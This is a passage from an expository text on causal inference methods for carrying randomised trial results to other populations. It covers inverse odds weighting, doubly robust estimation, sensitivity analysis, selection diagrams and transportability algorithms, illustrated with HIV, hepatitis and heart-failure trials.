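The estimate is correct if either the outcome model or the weights are correct. Suppose the outcome model leaves out age and predicts the trial average of 56.4 for everyone on the drug. It is then 3.6 points too low for younger people and 14.4 too high for older people. With correct weights, the average correction is 0.3 × 3.6 − 0.7 × 14.4 = −9, so the estimate is 56.4 − 9 = 47.4. If instead the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the model's errors average zero within each age group. The average correction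 is then zero whatever weight each group gets, and the first sum alone gives 47.4.

Dahabreh and colleagues point out that the two simpler methods are special cases of this one. It reduces to weighting when the outcome model predicts zero for everyone, and to outcome modelling when every weight is zero.

Double robustness protects against a badly chosen model but not against a missing variable. If nobody recorded age, neither model can include it, and the doubly robust estimate will be 8.4, the same as the uncorrected one. Even with the right covariates, combining a poor outcome model with highly variable weights can give a worse estimate than using the same outcome model alone.

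Dahabreh and colleagues applied all three methods to the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, in which 780 of 2,099 eligible heart patients agreed to be randomly assigned to surgery or drugs alone. In the trial, surgery lowered the ten-year risk of death by an estimated 3.0 percentage points. For the patients who declined, the estimate was 1.3 points with outcome modelling, 1.9 with weighting and 1.4 with the doubly robust method, and every confidence interval included zero. The similarity of these three estimates suggests that the choice of model made little difference, but it can't show whether unmeasured covariates mattered, because all three methods used the same covariates.

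### The cost of weighting

Weighting makes an estimate less precise because a few people count for many. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For the invented trial it is

1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) = 390.

The reweighted trial is about as precise as an unweighted trial of 390 people, and its confidence interval is about 60% wider than the original trial's. If the trial had enrolled only 20 older people among its 1,000, each would have had a weight of 35, and the effective sample size would have been 41.

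In one scenario simulated by Dahabreh and colleagues, 200 people from a cohort of 2,000 joined a trial, and a strong effect modifier influenced who joined. The variance of the estimated effect was 0.08 with outcome modelling, 1.13 with weighting and 0.15 with a doubly robust estimator. The comparison favours outcome modelling because the analysts used the correct form of the outcome model, which nobody knows in practice. An older version of the weighted estimator, which divides by n₀ instead of the sum of the weights, had a variance of 4.45. It can also produce impossible estimates, such as a survival rate above 100%, and the tutorial advises against using it.

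The choice of covariates affects precision too. Suppose people who live near the trial's hospital are much more likely to join, but distance has no bearing on the outcome. Including distance in the participation model makes the weights more variable without removing any bias.

Analysts sometimes cap the largest weights, which changes the population the estimate describes. In the invented trial, capping the older participants' weights at 2 gives a benefit of 5.4 points. That is correct for a population in which 57% of people are older, but in the target population 70% are.

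### When the trial has nobody to weight

Without its 200 older people, the invented trial would have no valid weight for older participants, because 700/0 is undefined. The remaining 800 people all come from a group with an average benefit of 10 points, so any weighting by age would give an estimate of 10, although the true figure for the target is still 4.4.

If the records give age in years, an outcome model can produce an estimate for older people by extending the trend seen in younger patients, but the trial has no evidence on whether that trend continues. The doubly robust estimator relies on the same extrapolation. If b is the unknown benefit for older people, the average benefit in the target population is 3 + 0.7b. A doctor who is sure that b lies between 0 and 10 can conclude that the average is between 3 and 10. Otherwise, the analyst can limit the target to younger people, for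 whom the benefit is 10, and state that the benefit for the other 70% is unknown.

The inverse odds of all the participants should add up to roughly the size of the target sample, and a total far from that is a warning sign. In the full trial they add up to 800 × 0.375 + 200 × 3.5 = 1,000, which matches the target sample, but without the older participants they add up to only 300. The check works only for covariates in the participation model. An analyst who left age out of the model would get a total of exactly 1,000 even if the trial had no older participants.

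*Bridged treatment comparisons* (2022) compares three-drug and one-drug treatment for HIV by joining two trials, ACTG 175 and ACTG 320, that both had a two-drug group. If weighting had made the ACTG 175 patients resemble those in ACTG 320, the two-drug groups should have had similar results. Their results differed, even after the analysts added the CD4 count, which measures the immune cells that HIV destroys, to the weighting. The weighted size of the ACTG 175 group was nearly double what it should have been, probably because that trial could not include patients with the lowest CD4 counts. The analysts then restricted the comparison to patients with counts between 50 and 300. Among them, the one-year risk of a bad outcome was 21 percentage points lower on three drugs than on one, but this result no longer described the whole ACTG 320 population.

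Trials create such gaps on purpose when they exclude people. Dahabreh and colleagues therefore recommend applying a trial's entry rules to the target sample too. This is statistically sound but often removes the patients doctors are most worried about. For example, researchers could not have used any weighting of RALES to estimate spironolactone's effect on Ontario patients whose potassium was above the trial's limit.

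### The ACTG 320 trial

Cole and Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing evidence from randomized clinical trials to target populations*, gave the best-known early demonstration of weighting. They used ACTG 320, a trial that enrolled 1,156 people with HIV in 1996 and early 1997 and tested adding a protease inhibitor, then a new kind of drug, to two older drugs. Their target population was people infected with HIV in the United States in 2006, as estimated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They weighted the trial participants to match this population on age, sex and race.

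In the trial, the hazard ratio for AIDS or death was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.77), meaning that patients on the new combination developed AIDS or died at about half the rate of the others. After weighting, it was 0.57 (0.33 to 1.00), so the estimated benefit was slightly smaller in the target population and much less certain. The change is small compared with the width of either interval. The trial admitted only people with CD4 counts of 200 or below. Many people with HIV have higher counts, and the weighted estimate applies to them only if the hazard ratio does not depend on CD4 count.

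In *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials using Inverse Probability of Sampling Weights*, Buchanan, Hudgens and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the trial with a different outcome, the change in CD4 count after four weeks, and included CD4 count at the start among the possible covariates. For men and women together, the protease inhibitor raised the count by 19 cells per cubic millimetre in the trial and by 17 after weighting to all Americans with HIV. For women alone, weighting raised the estimate from 24 (7 to 41) to 46 (23 to 70).

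Buchanan and colleagues conclude that the trial may understate the benefit for the 280,000 American women with HIV. But they represented those women with a sample of 493 cohort members who had never taken combination therapy and had CD4 counts of 200 or below. The weighted estimate applies to women like these, presumably a minority of the 280,000.

Researchers now use the method on much larger trials. *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* reweighted 29,130 participants in a trial in Zambia and South Africa to match 5,076 people from household surveys of the same areas. The covariates included age, sex, education, alcohol use and number of sexual partners. In one of the trial's two intervention groups, the weighted three-year risk of catching HIV was 1.86 percentage points lower than under standard care (0.09 to 3.80), a larger reduction than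 in the unweighted data.

### Allowing for unmeasured differences

Buchanan and colleagues also simulated what happens when an analyst misses an effect modifier. Two characteristics equally influenced both who joined the trial and how much the treatment helped, but the weights used only one. Weighting removed about half of the bias. In one scenario, where the true effect was 2, the average error fell from 0.8 to 0.4, but the nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true effect in only 32% of the simulated data sets. In harsher scenarios it almost never did. A partly corrected estimate can therefore be closer to the truth than the raw one and still have a seriously misleading margin of error.

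Since the data cannot reveal such a gap, Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, propose assuming various sizes for it and seeing how the answer changes. Their bias function is the difference in average outcome between participants and non-participants who have the same covariates and get the same treatment:

u(a, X) = E[Yᵃ | X, S = 1] − E[Yᵃ | X, S = 0].

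When higher scores are better, u(0, X) is positive if participants would do better on the placebo than similar people outside the trial. The difference δ(X) = u(1, X) − u(0, X) is how much more participants gain from the drug than similar people outside the trial. An analyst corrects the estimated effect by subtracting the average of δ(X) over the target population. This correction works with all three estimators.

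Suppose participants in the invented trial had milder disease than other people of their age, and nobody recorded it. If milder disease raises every score by 5 points, on drug and placebo alike, then u(0) is 5, δ is 0 and the estimated benefit is still 4.4. If it also makes the drug work better by 2 points, δ is 2 and the benefit in the target is only 2.4. The benefit disappears when δ reaches 4.4. Correcting for age lowered the estimate by 4 points, from 8.4 to 4.4, so to remove the remaining benefit, the unrecorded difference would have to matter slightly more than age did, on top of the age correction. A doctor can judge whether that is plausible without knowing exactly what the difference is.

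Dahabreh and colleagues suggest basing the range of values on how much effects vary between subgroups or between similar trials. When they tried the method on two centres of the HALT-C hepatitis trial, they used the variation among all ten centres as a guide. They defend giving a range of answers instead of one, which some readers dislike, as a fair reflection of what the data can show. A more serious weakness is that an analyst who wants a firm conclusion can pick a narrow range. Reporting the value of δ that would overturn the conclusion, as in the example, makes this harder. The method also suits scores better than risks, because subtracting a constant from a small risk can make it negative.

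Researchers can take a different approach when they know which covariate is missing. Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, deal with effect modifiers that the trial recorded but the target's data lack. If the target's records in the example did not give age, the analyst could try different shares of older people. The average benefit would be 6 points if 50% of the target population were older and 2.8 points if 90% were. The analyst needs only a plausible range for this share, which outside statistics can often supply, but the method does not address modifiers that the trial failed to record.

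### When taking part changes the outcome

The consistency condition requires that being in a trial affects people only through the treatment. Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2024), in *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, call any other influence of participation a trial engagement effect. Dahabreh and colleagues give the example of an obesity surgery trial, where staff at the regular check-ups may recommend diet and exercise, and even the invitation to join may lead people to watch their weight. They also cite an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to give informed consent or not, then gave everyone a placebo as a sleeping aid. Those who had not given consent reported better sleep.

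Let Y(s, a) be a person's outcome on treatment a, with trial procedures if s = 1 and usual care if s = 0. If the other conditions hold, weighting gives the average of Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) in the target population, which is the drug's effect if everyone there also got the trial's check-ups and attention. A health service usually wants the average of Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), which is the drug's effect under usual care.

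Ung and colleagues show that the two averages are equal if participation and treatment do not interact. In the strictest form of this assumption, every individual satisfies

Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0).

The equality only needs to hold on average among people with the same covariates. The formulas for the estimators stay the same, and only the interpretation of the result changes. If check-ups in the invented trial add 5 points to everyone's score, younger patients outside it would average 55 and 45 instead of 60 and 50. The benefit would still be 10, but the predicted scores of 47.4 and 43 for the target would both be 5 points too high.

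Whether the assumption holds depends on the scale used to measure the effect, so evidence for it is easy to misread. Ung and colleagues discuss a statin trial whose participants also get better blood pressure care than the target population. They cite HOPE-3, which randomly assigned more than 12,000 people to a statin or placebo and also to blood pressure drugs or placebo, and found no strong evidence of an interaction on the relative scale. The formula above requires there to be no interaction on the absolute scale. If a statin cuts the risk of a heart attack by the same proportion for everyone, it prevents fewer heart attacks when better blood pressure care has lowered the baseline risk, so the two interact on the absolute scale. Ung and colleagues also give a version of their result for the relative scale, but it requires data on the outcomes of untreated people in the target population.

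For spironolactone, the assumption is hard to believe on either scale. The regular potassium tests in RALES mainly protected patients on the drug, because the drug raised their potassium. With fewer tests, the drug would probably have compared less favourably with placebo. RALES can more directly support an estimate of the drug's effect with trial-style monitoring, but that estimate is useful only to health services prepared to do the blood tests.

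## Causal diagrams that show when transport is possible

Reweighting a trial requires exchangeability between trial and target. It is hard to tell from a list of twenty characteristics whether adjusting for them achieves this. Computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim proposed working this out from a causal diagram that marks where the two populations may differ. Depending on the diagram, a result may carry over unchanged, may need ordinary reweighting or some other correction, or cannot be carried over at all.

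### Threats and licences

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observed that most writing on extending study results consisted of "threats", or things that might go wrong. One such threat is that a trial's patients were younger than most. Pearl and Bareinboim wanted licences instead, meaning stated assumptions that, if true, would permit someone to transfer a result to another population and would determine how to do it.

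They thought researchers had reasons to avoid stating their assumptions. Citing a threat to validity looks prudent, but stating an assumption looks like endorsing it, and the more explicit the assumption is, the more easily critics can imagine how it could fail. Researchers therefore "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". There was also a technical obstacle, because anyone can describe a threat in plain English, but stating the assumptions that license transport requires a notation for what differs between two populations.

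### Interventions and selection nodes

In Pearl and Bareinboim's notation, X is the treatment, Y is the outcome and Z is another measured variable. (In the weighting formulas above, X stood for the covariates.) P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people who happen to get treatment x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if everyone got x, whatever they or their doctors would have chosen. The two differ when there is confounding, as when doctors withhold spironolactone from people with bad kidneys. A randomised trial measures P(y | do(x)) directly for the population its participants represent. Like random assignment, do(x) deletes every arrow into X in the diagram. It also sets X to x and changes nothing else.

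Each variable in the diagram depends on its direct causes and on unmeasured background factors. Its mechanism is the rule that determines its value from these causes and factors, together with how common the background factors are. In a selection diagram, a selection node, S, has an arrow into any variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations.

The analyst makes the important assumptions by leaving selection nodes out. An arrow from S to age means only that the age distributions may differ between the populations. Omitting an arrow from S to the outcome means assuming that the outcome arises from its direct causes in the same way in both populations, which may be false. An analyst could avoid all such assumptions by putting a selection node on every variable, but could then use nothing from the trial.

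An analyst drawing the diagram for spironolactone in 1999 could easily have thought to include an arrow from S to kidney disease, since patients in ordinary practice are usually sicker than trial patients. An arrow from S to blood potassium would have been easier to miss. Leaving it out would have meant claiming that potassium responds to the drug the same way in Ontario as in RALES, where the investigators checked patients' potassium regularly.

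### Three examples from Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles and ask what the treatment would do in New York, where researchers can collect records but can't repeat the trial. Below, P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and Q for probabilities in New York. In all three examples, unmeasured factors may affect both whether people take the treatment and how well they do, so researchers can't work out the treatment's effect from the New York records alone.

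#### Age

New Yorkers are older on average, and age affects both who seeks treatment and the outcome:

```
S          →  age
age        →  treatment
age        →  outcome
treatment  →  outcome
```

The transport formula, which combines the trial's results with data from the target, is

Q(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × Q(z), summing over ages z.

This is the same calculation that turned the invented trial's benefit of 8.4 points into 4.4. What the diagram adds is a justification, which has three steps:

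1. Split the New York result by age: Q(y | do(x)) = Σ Q(y | do(x), z) × Q(z | do(x)).
2. The cities differ only in age, so people of the same age respond alike in both. Replace Q(y | do(x), z) with P(y | do(x), z), which the trial measured.
3. The treatment cannot change anyone's age. Replace Q(z | do(x)) with Q(z).

#### Language skill

Now suppose nobody recorded age. The researchers recorded language skill, which has no effect on the treatment or the outcome but tends to increase with age. More people have strong language skills in New York than in Los Angeles. There are at least two possible reasons, shown here with invented figures in which the treatment benefits younger people by 10 points and older people by 2:

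| | Share who are older | Strong skills among younger people | Strong skills among older people | Strong skills overall | True average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 50% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 6 |
| New York, if people there learn earlier | 50% | 32% | 72% | 52% | 6 |
| New York, if people there are older | 80% | 20% | 60% | 52% | 3.6 |

In the Los Angeles trial, the average benefit is 4 points among people with strong skills, most of whom are older, and 7.33 among everyone else. Reweighting by skill gives 0.52 × 4 + 0.48 × 7.33 = 5.6 points for New York, which is wrong in both cases. If New Yorkers learn earlier, S points only to language skill, and the Los Angeles average applies unchanged:

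Q(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)).

If New Yorkers are older, S points to age, and a correct adjustment needs age data, which nobody recorded. Step 2 of the derivation fails in both cases because people with the same language skill are likely to differ in age between the two cities.

The share of people with strong skills is 52% in both versions of New York, so data on skill can't show which version is true. Records of treatment and outcomes might help. If the cities differ only in how early people learn, they should have the same treatment rate, and treated people should have the same outcomes in both cities, as should untreated people. A clear difference in treatment rates or in either group's outcomes would rule out that explanation, but finding no difference wouldn't prove it.

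#### A biological marker

In the last example, Z is a marker such as cholesterol, which the treatment changes and which affects the disease. Pearl and Bareinboim suggest how two populations might come to differ in this way. Once a trial has shown that a marker predicts a disease, companies start selling other products that control the marker, and a later population may then respond to the treatment differently. The diagram is

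```
S          →  marker
treatment  →  marker  →  outcome
treatment  →  outcome
```

Here step 3 fails, because the treatment does change the marker. The correct weights come from the marker's distribution among treated people in New York:

Q(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × Q(z | x), summing over marker levels z.

Suppose 80% of treated patients with a low marker recover, compared with 40% of those with a high one. The treatment produces a low marker in 70% of patients in Los Angeles but only 40% in New York. Recovery among the treated is then

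0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68% in Los Angeles, and

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56% in New York.

The analyst repeats the calculation for untreated people, and the difference between the two results is the effect.

Weighting by the marker levels of all New Yorkers would give the wrong answer. If a quarter of them take the treatment and 20% of the rest have a low marker, then 25% of the whole city has a low marker. The formula for age would therefore predict 50% recovery instead of the correct 56%.

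Unlike reweighting by age, the marker formula requires data on New Yorkers who already take the treatment. It also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the treatment and the marker in New York. Pearl and Bareinboim note that if one does, researchers may be able to run a second randomised trial in New York that measures only the marker. This costs more than collecting records, but it does not require measuring the disease itself.

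Blood potassium is a marker of this kind for spironolactone. Kidney disease affects both prescribing and potassium, so an analyst would have to apply the formula separately to patients with different levels of kidney function.

### The S-admissibility test

Step 2 is the one that lets an analyst use Los Angeles data in place of New York data, and Pearl and Bareinboim give a test for when it is allowed. A set of variables Z is S-admissible if Z and X together block every path between S and Y, once the arrows into X have been deleted. In symbols, the condition is

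Y ⊥ S | Z, X in the diagram without arrows into X,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the variables after the bar are held fixed.

A path is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path if at least one of the path's arrows starts at that variable. A collider, which is a variable that two of the path's arrows point to, blocks the path until the analyst holds it, or one of its effects, fixed.

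The age diagram passes the test because, after deleting the arrow from age to treatment, the only path from S to the outcome is S → age → outcome, and holding age fixed blocks it. The formula used for age is also correct for any set of characteristics that is measured before treatment and passes the test. S-admissibility is the graphical counterpart of exchangeability between trial and target.

The marker diagram passes too, but it fails if an unmeasured factor, such as frailty, affects both the marker and recovery:

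```
S  →  marker  ←  frailty  →  outcome
```

The marker is a collider on this path, so holding it fixed opens the path. If the analyst doesn't hold it fixed, the path S → marker → outcome stays open. Frailty is unmeasured, so the analyst can't adjust for it. Fewer New Yorkers reach a low marker, so those who do may be unusually sturdy, and the 80% recovery rate from Los Angeles may not apply to them. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, give an example in which an unmeasured common cause of Z and the outcome makes transport impossible, however much data researchers collect.

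### Cases that need no correction

Pearl and Bareinboim call a result directly transportable if it is the same in both populations. The average effect in the language example is directly transportable if the only difference is that New Yorkers learn earlier. The diagram shows this because no path connects S to the outcome unless the analyst creates one by holding language skill fixed. So adjusting for an observed difference can introduce an error.

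A result is trivially transportable if the target's own records are enough to estimate it. Suppose S points to the outcome and nothing unmeasured affects both treatment and outcome. The Los Angeles trial's result may then not hold in New York, but the trial isn't needed, because comparing treated and untreated New Yorkers gives the right answer.

Differences in who takes the treatment can also be ignored. If S points only to X, then do(x) deletes that arrow and nothing connects S to the outcome. Cinelli and Bareinboim (2019), in *Generalizability in Causal Inference*, conclude that transport depends on potential effect modifiers and not on people's propensity to get the treatment.

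This is true of the effect of treating everyone, which do(x) describes, but the average effect among the people who actually take a drug depends on who they are. Doctors in Ontario gave spironolactone to many patients whose potassium had recently been above the trial's limit, and choosing different patients would probably have led to fewer admissions.

### What the completeness result proves

Larger diagrams require longer derivations. The aim is to rewrite the target quantity so that no term involves both do(x) and S. Terms with do(x) then come from the trial, and terms with S come from the target's records. The rewriting uses the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995. Each rule allows a substitution when certain paths in the diagram are blocked.

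In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the treatment changes a variable W, which changes Z, which affects the outcome, and the populations differ in how Z responds to W. The rules lead to

Q(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × [Σ P(w | do(x)) × Q(z | w)],

where the outer sum is over z and the inner one over w. The trial provides the treatment's effect on W, and the New York records show how Z depends on W there. Researchers can also use such a formula before collecting any data, to find out which variables they don't need to measure.

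An analyst who applies the rules and finds no formula cannot conclude that none exists. For transport from one population to another, Bareinboim and Pearl, in *Transportability of Causal Effects*, gave a procedure that decides whether a formula exists. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, turned this into an algorithm that also produces the formula. It breaks the problem into pieces, based on which variables share unmeasured causes. For each piece, it checks whether the trial's result applies directly and whether the target's records are enough. If neither works for some piece, the algorithm stops and returns the part of the diagram responsible. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that the algorithm is complete, meaning that whenever it fails, no formula exists.

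The smallest diagram for which transport is impossible has an arrow from treatment to outcome, an unmeasured factor that affects both, and an arrow from S to the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that transport is impossible here by constructing two models, each a set of equations, that produce the same available data but imply different treatment effects in the target population.

Half the people in each city carry a gene that nobody has measured. Carriers always take the drug and non-carriers never do, unless a trial makes them. In Los Angeles, people recover only if they go against this habit. The Los Angeles records therefore show nobody recovering, while in the trial half of each group recovers. In New York, the records show everyone recovering, which has two possible explanations:

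- New Yorkers recover only if they follow the habit. If everyone took the drug, 50% would recover.
- New Yorkers always recover. If everyone took the drug, 100% would recover.

Both explanations perfectly fit the Los Angeles trial and the records from both cities, so neither more data of the same kinds nor a better statistical method would help determine which is correct.

Completeness holds only when the analyst assumes nothing beyond the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim call their results a worst-case analysis because they allow for any variable to modify the effect of any other. An analyst who also assumes that some variables don't interact, or that an effect never reverses direction, can sometimes transport a result that the diagram alone would not allow, as Cinelli and Pearl did in the Russian roulette example.

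The theory also does not account for finite samples, so weighting estimates based on a correct formula can still have very wide margins of error.

### Combining several sources

Two studies can sometimes answer a question that neither could answer alone. Cinelli and Bareinboim describe a case in which the treatment affects the outcome only through Z. Researchers randomise the treatment in population A and randomise Z itself in population B. The formula for the target is

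Q(y | do(x)) = Σ P_B(y | do(z)) × P_A(z | do(x)), summing over values of z.

For example, suppose a drug brings blood pressure under control in 60% of patients in A, compared with 20% of patients who don't take it. In B, researchers control blood pressure in some other way, and 90% of people with controlled pressure avoid a stroke, compared with 70% of the others. In the target, the share who avoid a stroke would be

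0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82% with the drug, and

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74% without it.

Population A can have quite different stroke rates from the target, as long as the drug affects blood pressure the same way in both. Population B only needs to share the effect of blood pressure on strokes with the target. The drug might work differently in B, or not at all, but that doesn't matter because nobody there took it.

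A conventional meta-analysis, which averages the results of several studies, would not help here because the two studies estimate different things. Bareinboim and Pearl argue that averaging generally blurs differences between studies that an analyst could exploit. In *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, they extend the completeness proof to several populations, each with its own limited experiments. They show that there is an algorithm for combining these populations, and that if it fails, no formula exists.

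The weak point in the blood pressure example is the assumption that the drug affects strokes only through blood pressure. Doctors once relied on a similar assumption when they prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because these heartbeats predict death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. Adding a direct arrow from the drug to the outcome, to represent effects by other routes, makes the two-study formula invalid.

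### If nobody knows the diagram

One objection is that researchers rarely know the true diagram, let alone which mechanisms differ between two populations. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that selection nodes require more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram, but they reply that any attempt to justify carrying a result across needs this knowledge anyway. They argue that even when this knowledge is incomplete, the analysis shows what an analyst would need to know and how much the conclusion depends on what is missing. A diagram also lets other researchers see and dispute the assumptions.

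The reply is convincing against people who prefer weighting without a diagram. They assume exchangeability between trial and target, which also depends on what differs between the populations and is harder to judge than a diagram. But the reply doesn't make it any easier to find out what differs. An analyst who wrongly leaves out a selection node will get a wrong answer from a precise formula, and nothing in the output will show the mistake.

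The analyst can at least add each doubtful selection node in turn and see whether the formula changes. In the language example, if S points to age instead of language skill, there is no usable formula and the true benefit is 3.6 points instead of 6, so it would be worth finding out the ages of New Yorkers. If the formula stays the same wherever the doubtful nodes go, the analyst doesn't need to know where they belong.

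Researchers have also tried to replace some of the missing knowledge with data. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest that algorithms for inferring causal diagrams from data might help. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for finding S-admissible sets when the diagram is unknown. The method still assumes that both populations share one causal diagram.

### Transport through causal abstractions

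For a given question, the standard theory either provides a formula or shows that none exists. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) describes two situations in which this is little help. Its example is a study of a respiratory therapy in a city's hospitals, which doctors want to apply to a rural region. If an unmeasured factor such as socioeconomic status affects both who gets the therapy and who recovers, the theory may show that no formula exists, even though the study could still provide some information about the region. In the second situation, a formula exists but requires data from the region that nobody has collected.

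Felekis and colleagues look for a single map that converts the whole causal model of the source into that of the target. The idea comes from research on causal abstraction, which studies when one causal model faithfully represents another, usually in less detail. Here both models have the same variables and level of detail, so the map only has to change the variables whose mechanisms differ. If an exact map exists, it carries over the answers to all questions about the effects of interventions at once. However, several questions may each have a transport formula even when no single map works for all of them.

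When there is no exact map, the method finds an approximate one and uses its error to calculate a range that contains the true answer. The analyst must set a limit on how far the differing mechanisms may have shifted. To illustrate simply with the marker example, suppose nobody has data from New York, but experts are sure that the treatment gives between 40% and 70% of patients there a low marker. Recovery among the treated must then be between 56% and 68%, provided the rest of the diagram is right. The analyst can also specify the direction in which a mechanism has probably shifted, which narrows the range if the guess is correct.

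The method therefore relaxes the standard theory's requirements that an exact formula exist and that researchers have data from the target. It still requires the analyst to know which mechanisms differ and to assume that both populations share one diagram, which is the requirement people most often object to. The algorithm for finding the map is also limited to linear models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise.

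Felekis and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and one real ecological dataset, and the ranges contained the true answer in every case. Some ranges were too wide to be informative when no direction was specified. The tests allowed for shifts as large as those that had actually occurred. An analyst with no data from the target has to guess that size, and if the guess is too small, the true answer may fall outside the range.

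## How transported estimates compare with results in the target

The most direct way to test a transported estimate is to compare it with an effect that researchers measured in the target but left out of the calculation. Trials with several centres make this possible. An analyst can treat one centre as the trial and another as the target, predict the effect at the target from the first centre's results and the target patients' characteristics, and then compare the prediction with the randomised result at the target.

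### The HALT-C tests

Dahabreh and colleagues did this with HALT-C, the hepatitis trial on which they tried out their bias functions. HALT-C enrolled patients at ten centres who had chronic hepatitis C and advanced liver scarring, and whose earlier treatment had failed. It randomly assigned them to the drug peginterferon or to no treatment. The outcome in this analysis was the platelet count, which interferon lowers, after nine months. The source centre had complete data on 94 patients and the target centre on 92. Dahabreh and colleagues adjusted for 11 characteristics, including age, sex, smoking and starting platelet count.

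| | Effect on platelet count (thousands) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Source centre, crude | −24.9 | −53.3 to 3.5 |
| Source centre, adjusted | −36.4 | −55.6 to −17.1 |
| Transported to the target centre | −49.7 | −67.4 to −32.0 |
| Target centre, adjusted | −62.1 | −85.2 to −39.0 |
| Target centre, crude | −84.9 | −116.5 to −53.4 |

The crude figures compare the average counts of treated and untreated patients. The adjusted figures also correct for chance differences between the groups, which can be large in samples this small. At the target centre, the untreated patients happened to start with platelet counts 28 higher than those of the treated patients, so the crude effect there is probably exaggerated.

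The doubly robust transported estimate is about halfway between the two adjusted effects, so correcting for measured characteristics closed roughly half of the gap between the centres. An unmeasured difference could explain the rest if the bias function δ were about 12, meaning that interferon lowers the count by 12 less at the source centre than among similar patients at the target. Matching the crude effect would require a δ of about 35. Both values are well inside the range of −60 to 60 that Dahabreh and colleagues examined. (They also report that the estimated effect would change direction once δ fell below −25 or −30, but by their formula this happens only at about −50.) There may also be no unmeasured difference, since the confidence intervals for the transported and adjusted effects overlap heavily.

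Dahabreh and colleagues chose these two centres because their effects differed, so the case does not show how often transport works. The choice probably also made the test unfairly hard. When two small centres out of ten have very different results, some of the difference is likely due to chance, which adjusting for patients' characteristics cannot predict.

*Efficient and robust methods for causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) ran a second test on HALT-C, with the largest centre as the target. The doubly robust method predicted an effect of −42.6 (−49.7 to −35.4) from the 772 patients at the other nine centres. The effect measured among the 202 patients at the largest centre was −45.7 (−63.6 to −27.9). Outcome modelling and weighting gave almost the same prediction. The result is encouraging, but the comparison left out the nine centres' unadjusted effect, which may have been just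 as close. HALT-C is also an easy case, because every centre followed the same protocol and eligibility rules.

### Uses with no answer to check

Researchers usually transport a result because nobody has measured the effect in the target population, so they rarely find out whether they were right.

The PopART trial in Zambia and South Africa compared usual care with two programmes that offered HIV tests to whole communities. One programme treated everyone who tested positive straight away, while the other followed local treatment guidelines, which by 2016 also covered everyone with HIV. To the investigators' surprise, the immediate-treatment programme did not significantly reduce new infections. *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* reweighted the trial data to test whether the make-up of the sample explained this result. Women made up 68%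 or 69% of each trial group but 54% of the wider population, and the programmes had worked better in men.

The trial's original measure was infections between the first and third years. On that measure, the risk was 0.10 percentage points higher under immediate treatment than under usual care. After weighting, it was 0.34 points lower, with a confidence interval from 2.04 points lower to 0.96 higher. The analysts conclude that the sample's make-up partly explains the surprising result. They may be right, but the change of 0.44 points is small compared with the confidence interval, which is three points wide. Weighting also did not explain why immediate treatment did worse than the other programme, since the gap between them was 0.76 points before weighting and 0.84 after.

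Nobody could check the weighted estimates, because the surveys describe about 4.5 million adults but researchers tracked infections under each programme only in the trial's sample.

The iPrEx trial, run in six countries, tested PrEP, a daily pill that prevents HIV infection, in 2,499 men and transgender women who have sex with men. The pill cut infections by 44%. *Evaluating the impact of policies recommending PrEP to subpopulations* puts the effect at one infection prevented for every 49 people treated for a year. A clinic that can't afford to promote PrEP to everyone would like to know who benefits most, but the trial's subgroup results may be a poor guide if its participants differ from the clinic's patients.

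Mehrotra, Westreich and colleagues (2021), in *Transporting Subgroup Analyses of Randomized Controlled Trials*, therefore transported the subgroup results to two groups of Latino gay and bisexual men and transgender women, 210 in San Francisco and 263 in Chicago. They used a selection diagram to choose the covariates for each subgroup and then applied inverse odds weights. Both groups were quite different from the iPrEx participants, 59% of whom had recently had receptive anal sex without a condom, compared with 24% in San Francisco and 30% in Chicago.

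Cocaine users had the most to gain from PrEP in all three populations, but other rankings changed. When people were grouped by reported sexual role, the benefit was largest for "versatile" in iPrEx and for "bottom" in Chicago. PrEP also seemed to work differently for men and for transgender women in iPrEx, and this difference shrank after transport to San Francisco.

These results can't be checked either, because the target data came from a single survey in 2004 that did not follow anyone to see who caught HIV. Mehrotra and colleagues warn against acting on the figures. The confidence intervals were wide (only 131 iPrEx participants reported using cocaine), and the people who take PrEP reliably today probably differ from those who took it during the trial.

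### Foreign data in health technology assessment

Health technology assessment bodies advise governments on whether a treatment is worth paying for. They often have to rely on patient records from another country, especially for rare diseases, so transport methods ought to be useful to them.

By 2023, few studies had transported an estimate of a treatment's effectiveness or safety to a real-world population. *Use of transportability methods for real-world evidence generation* screened 458 records and found six. Two of the six discussed all the assumptions involved, and only one assessed how likely they were to hold.

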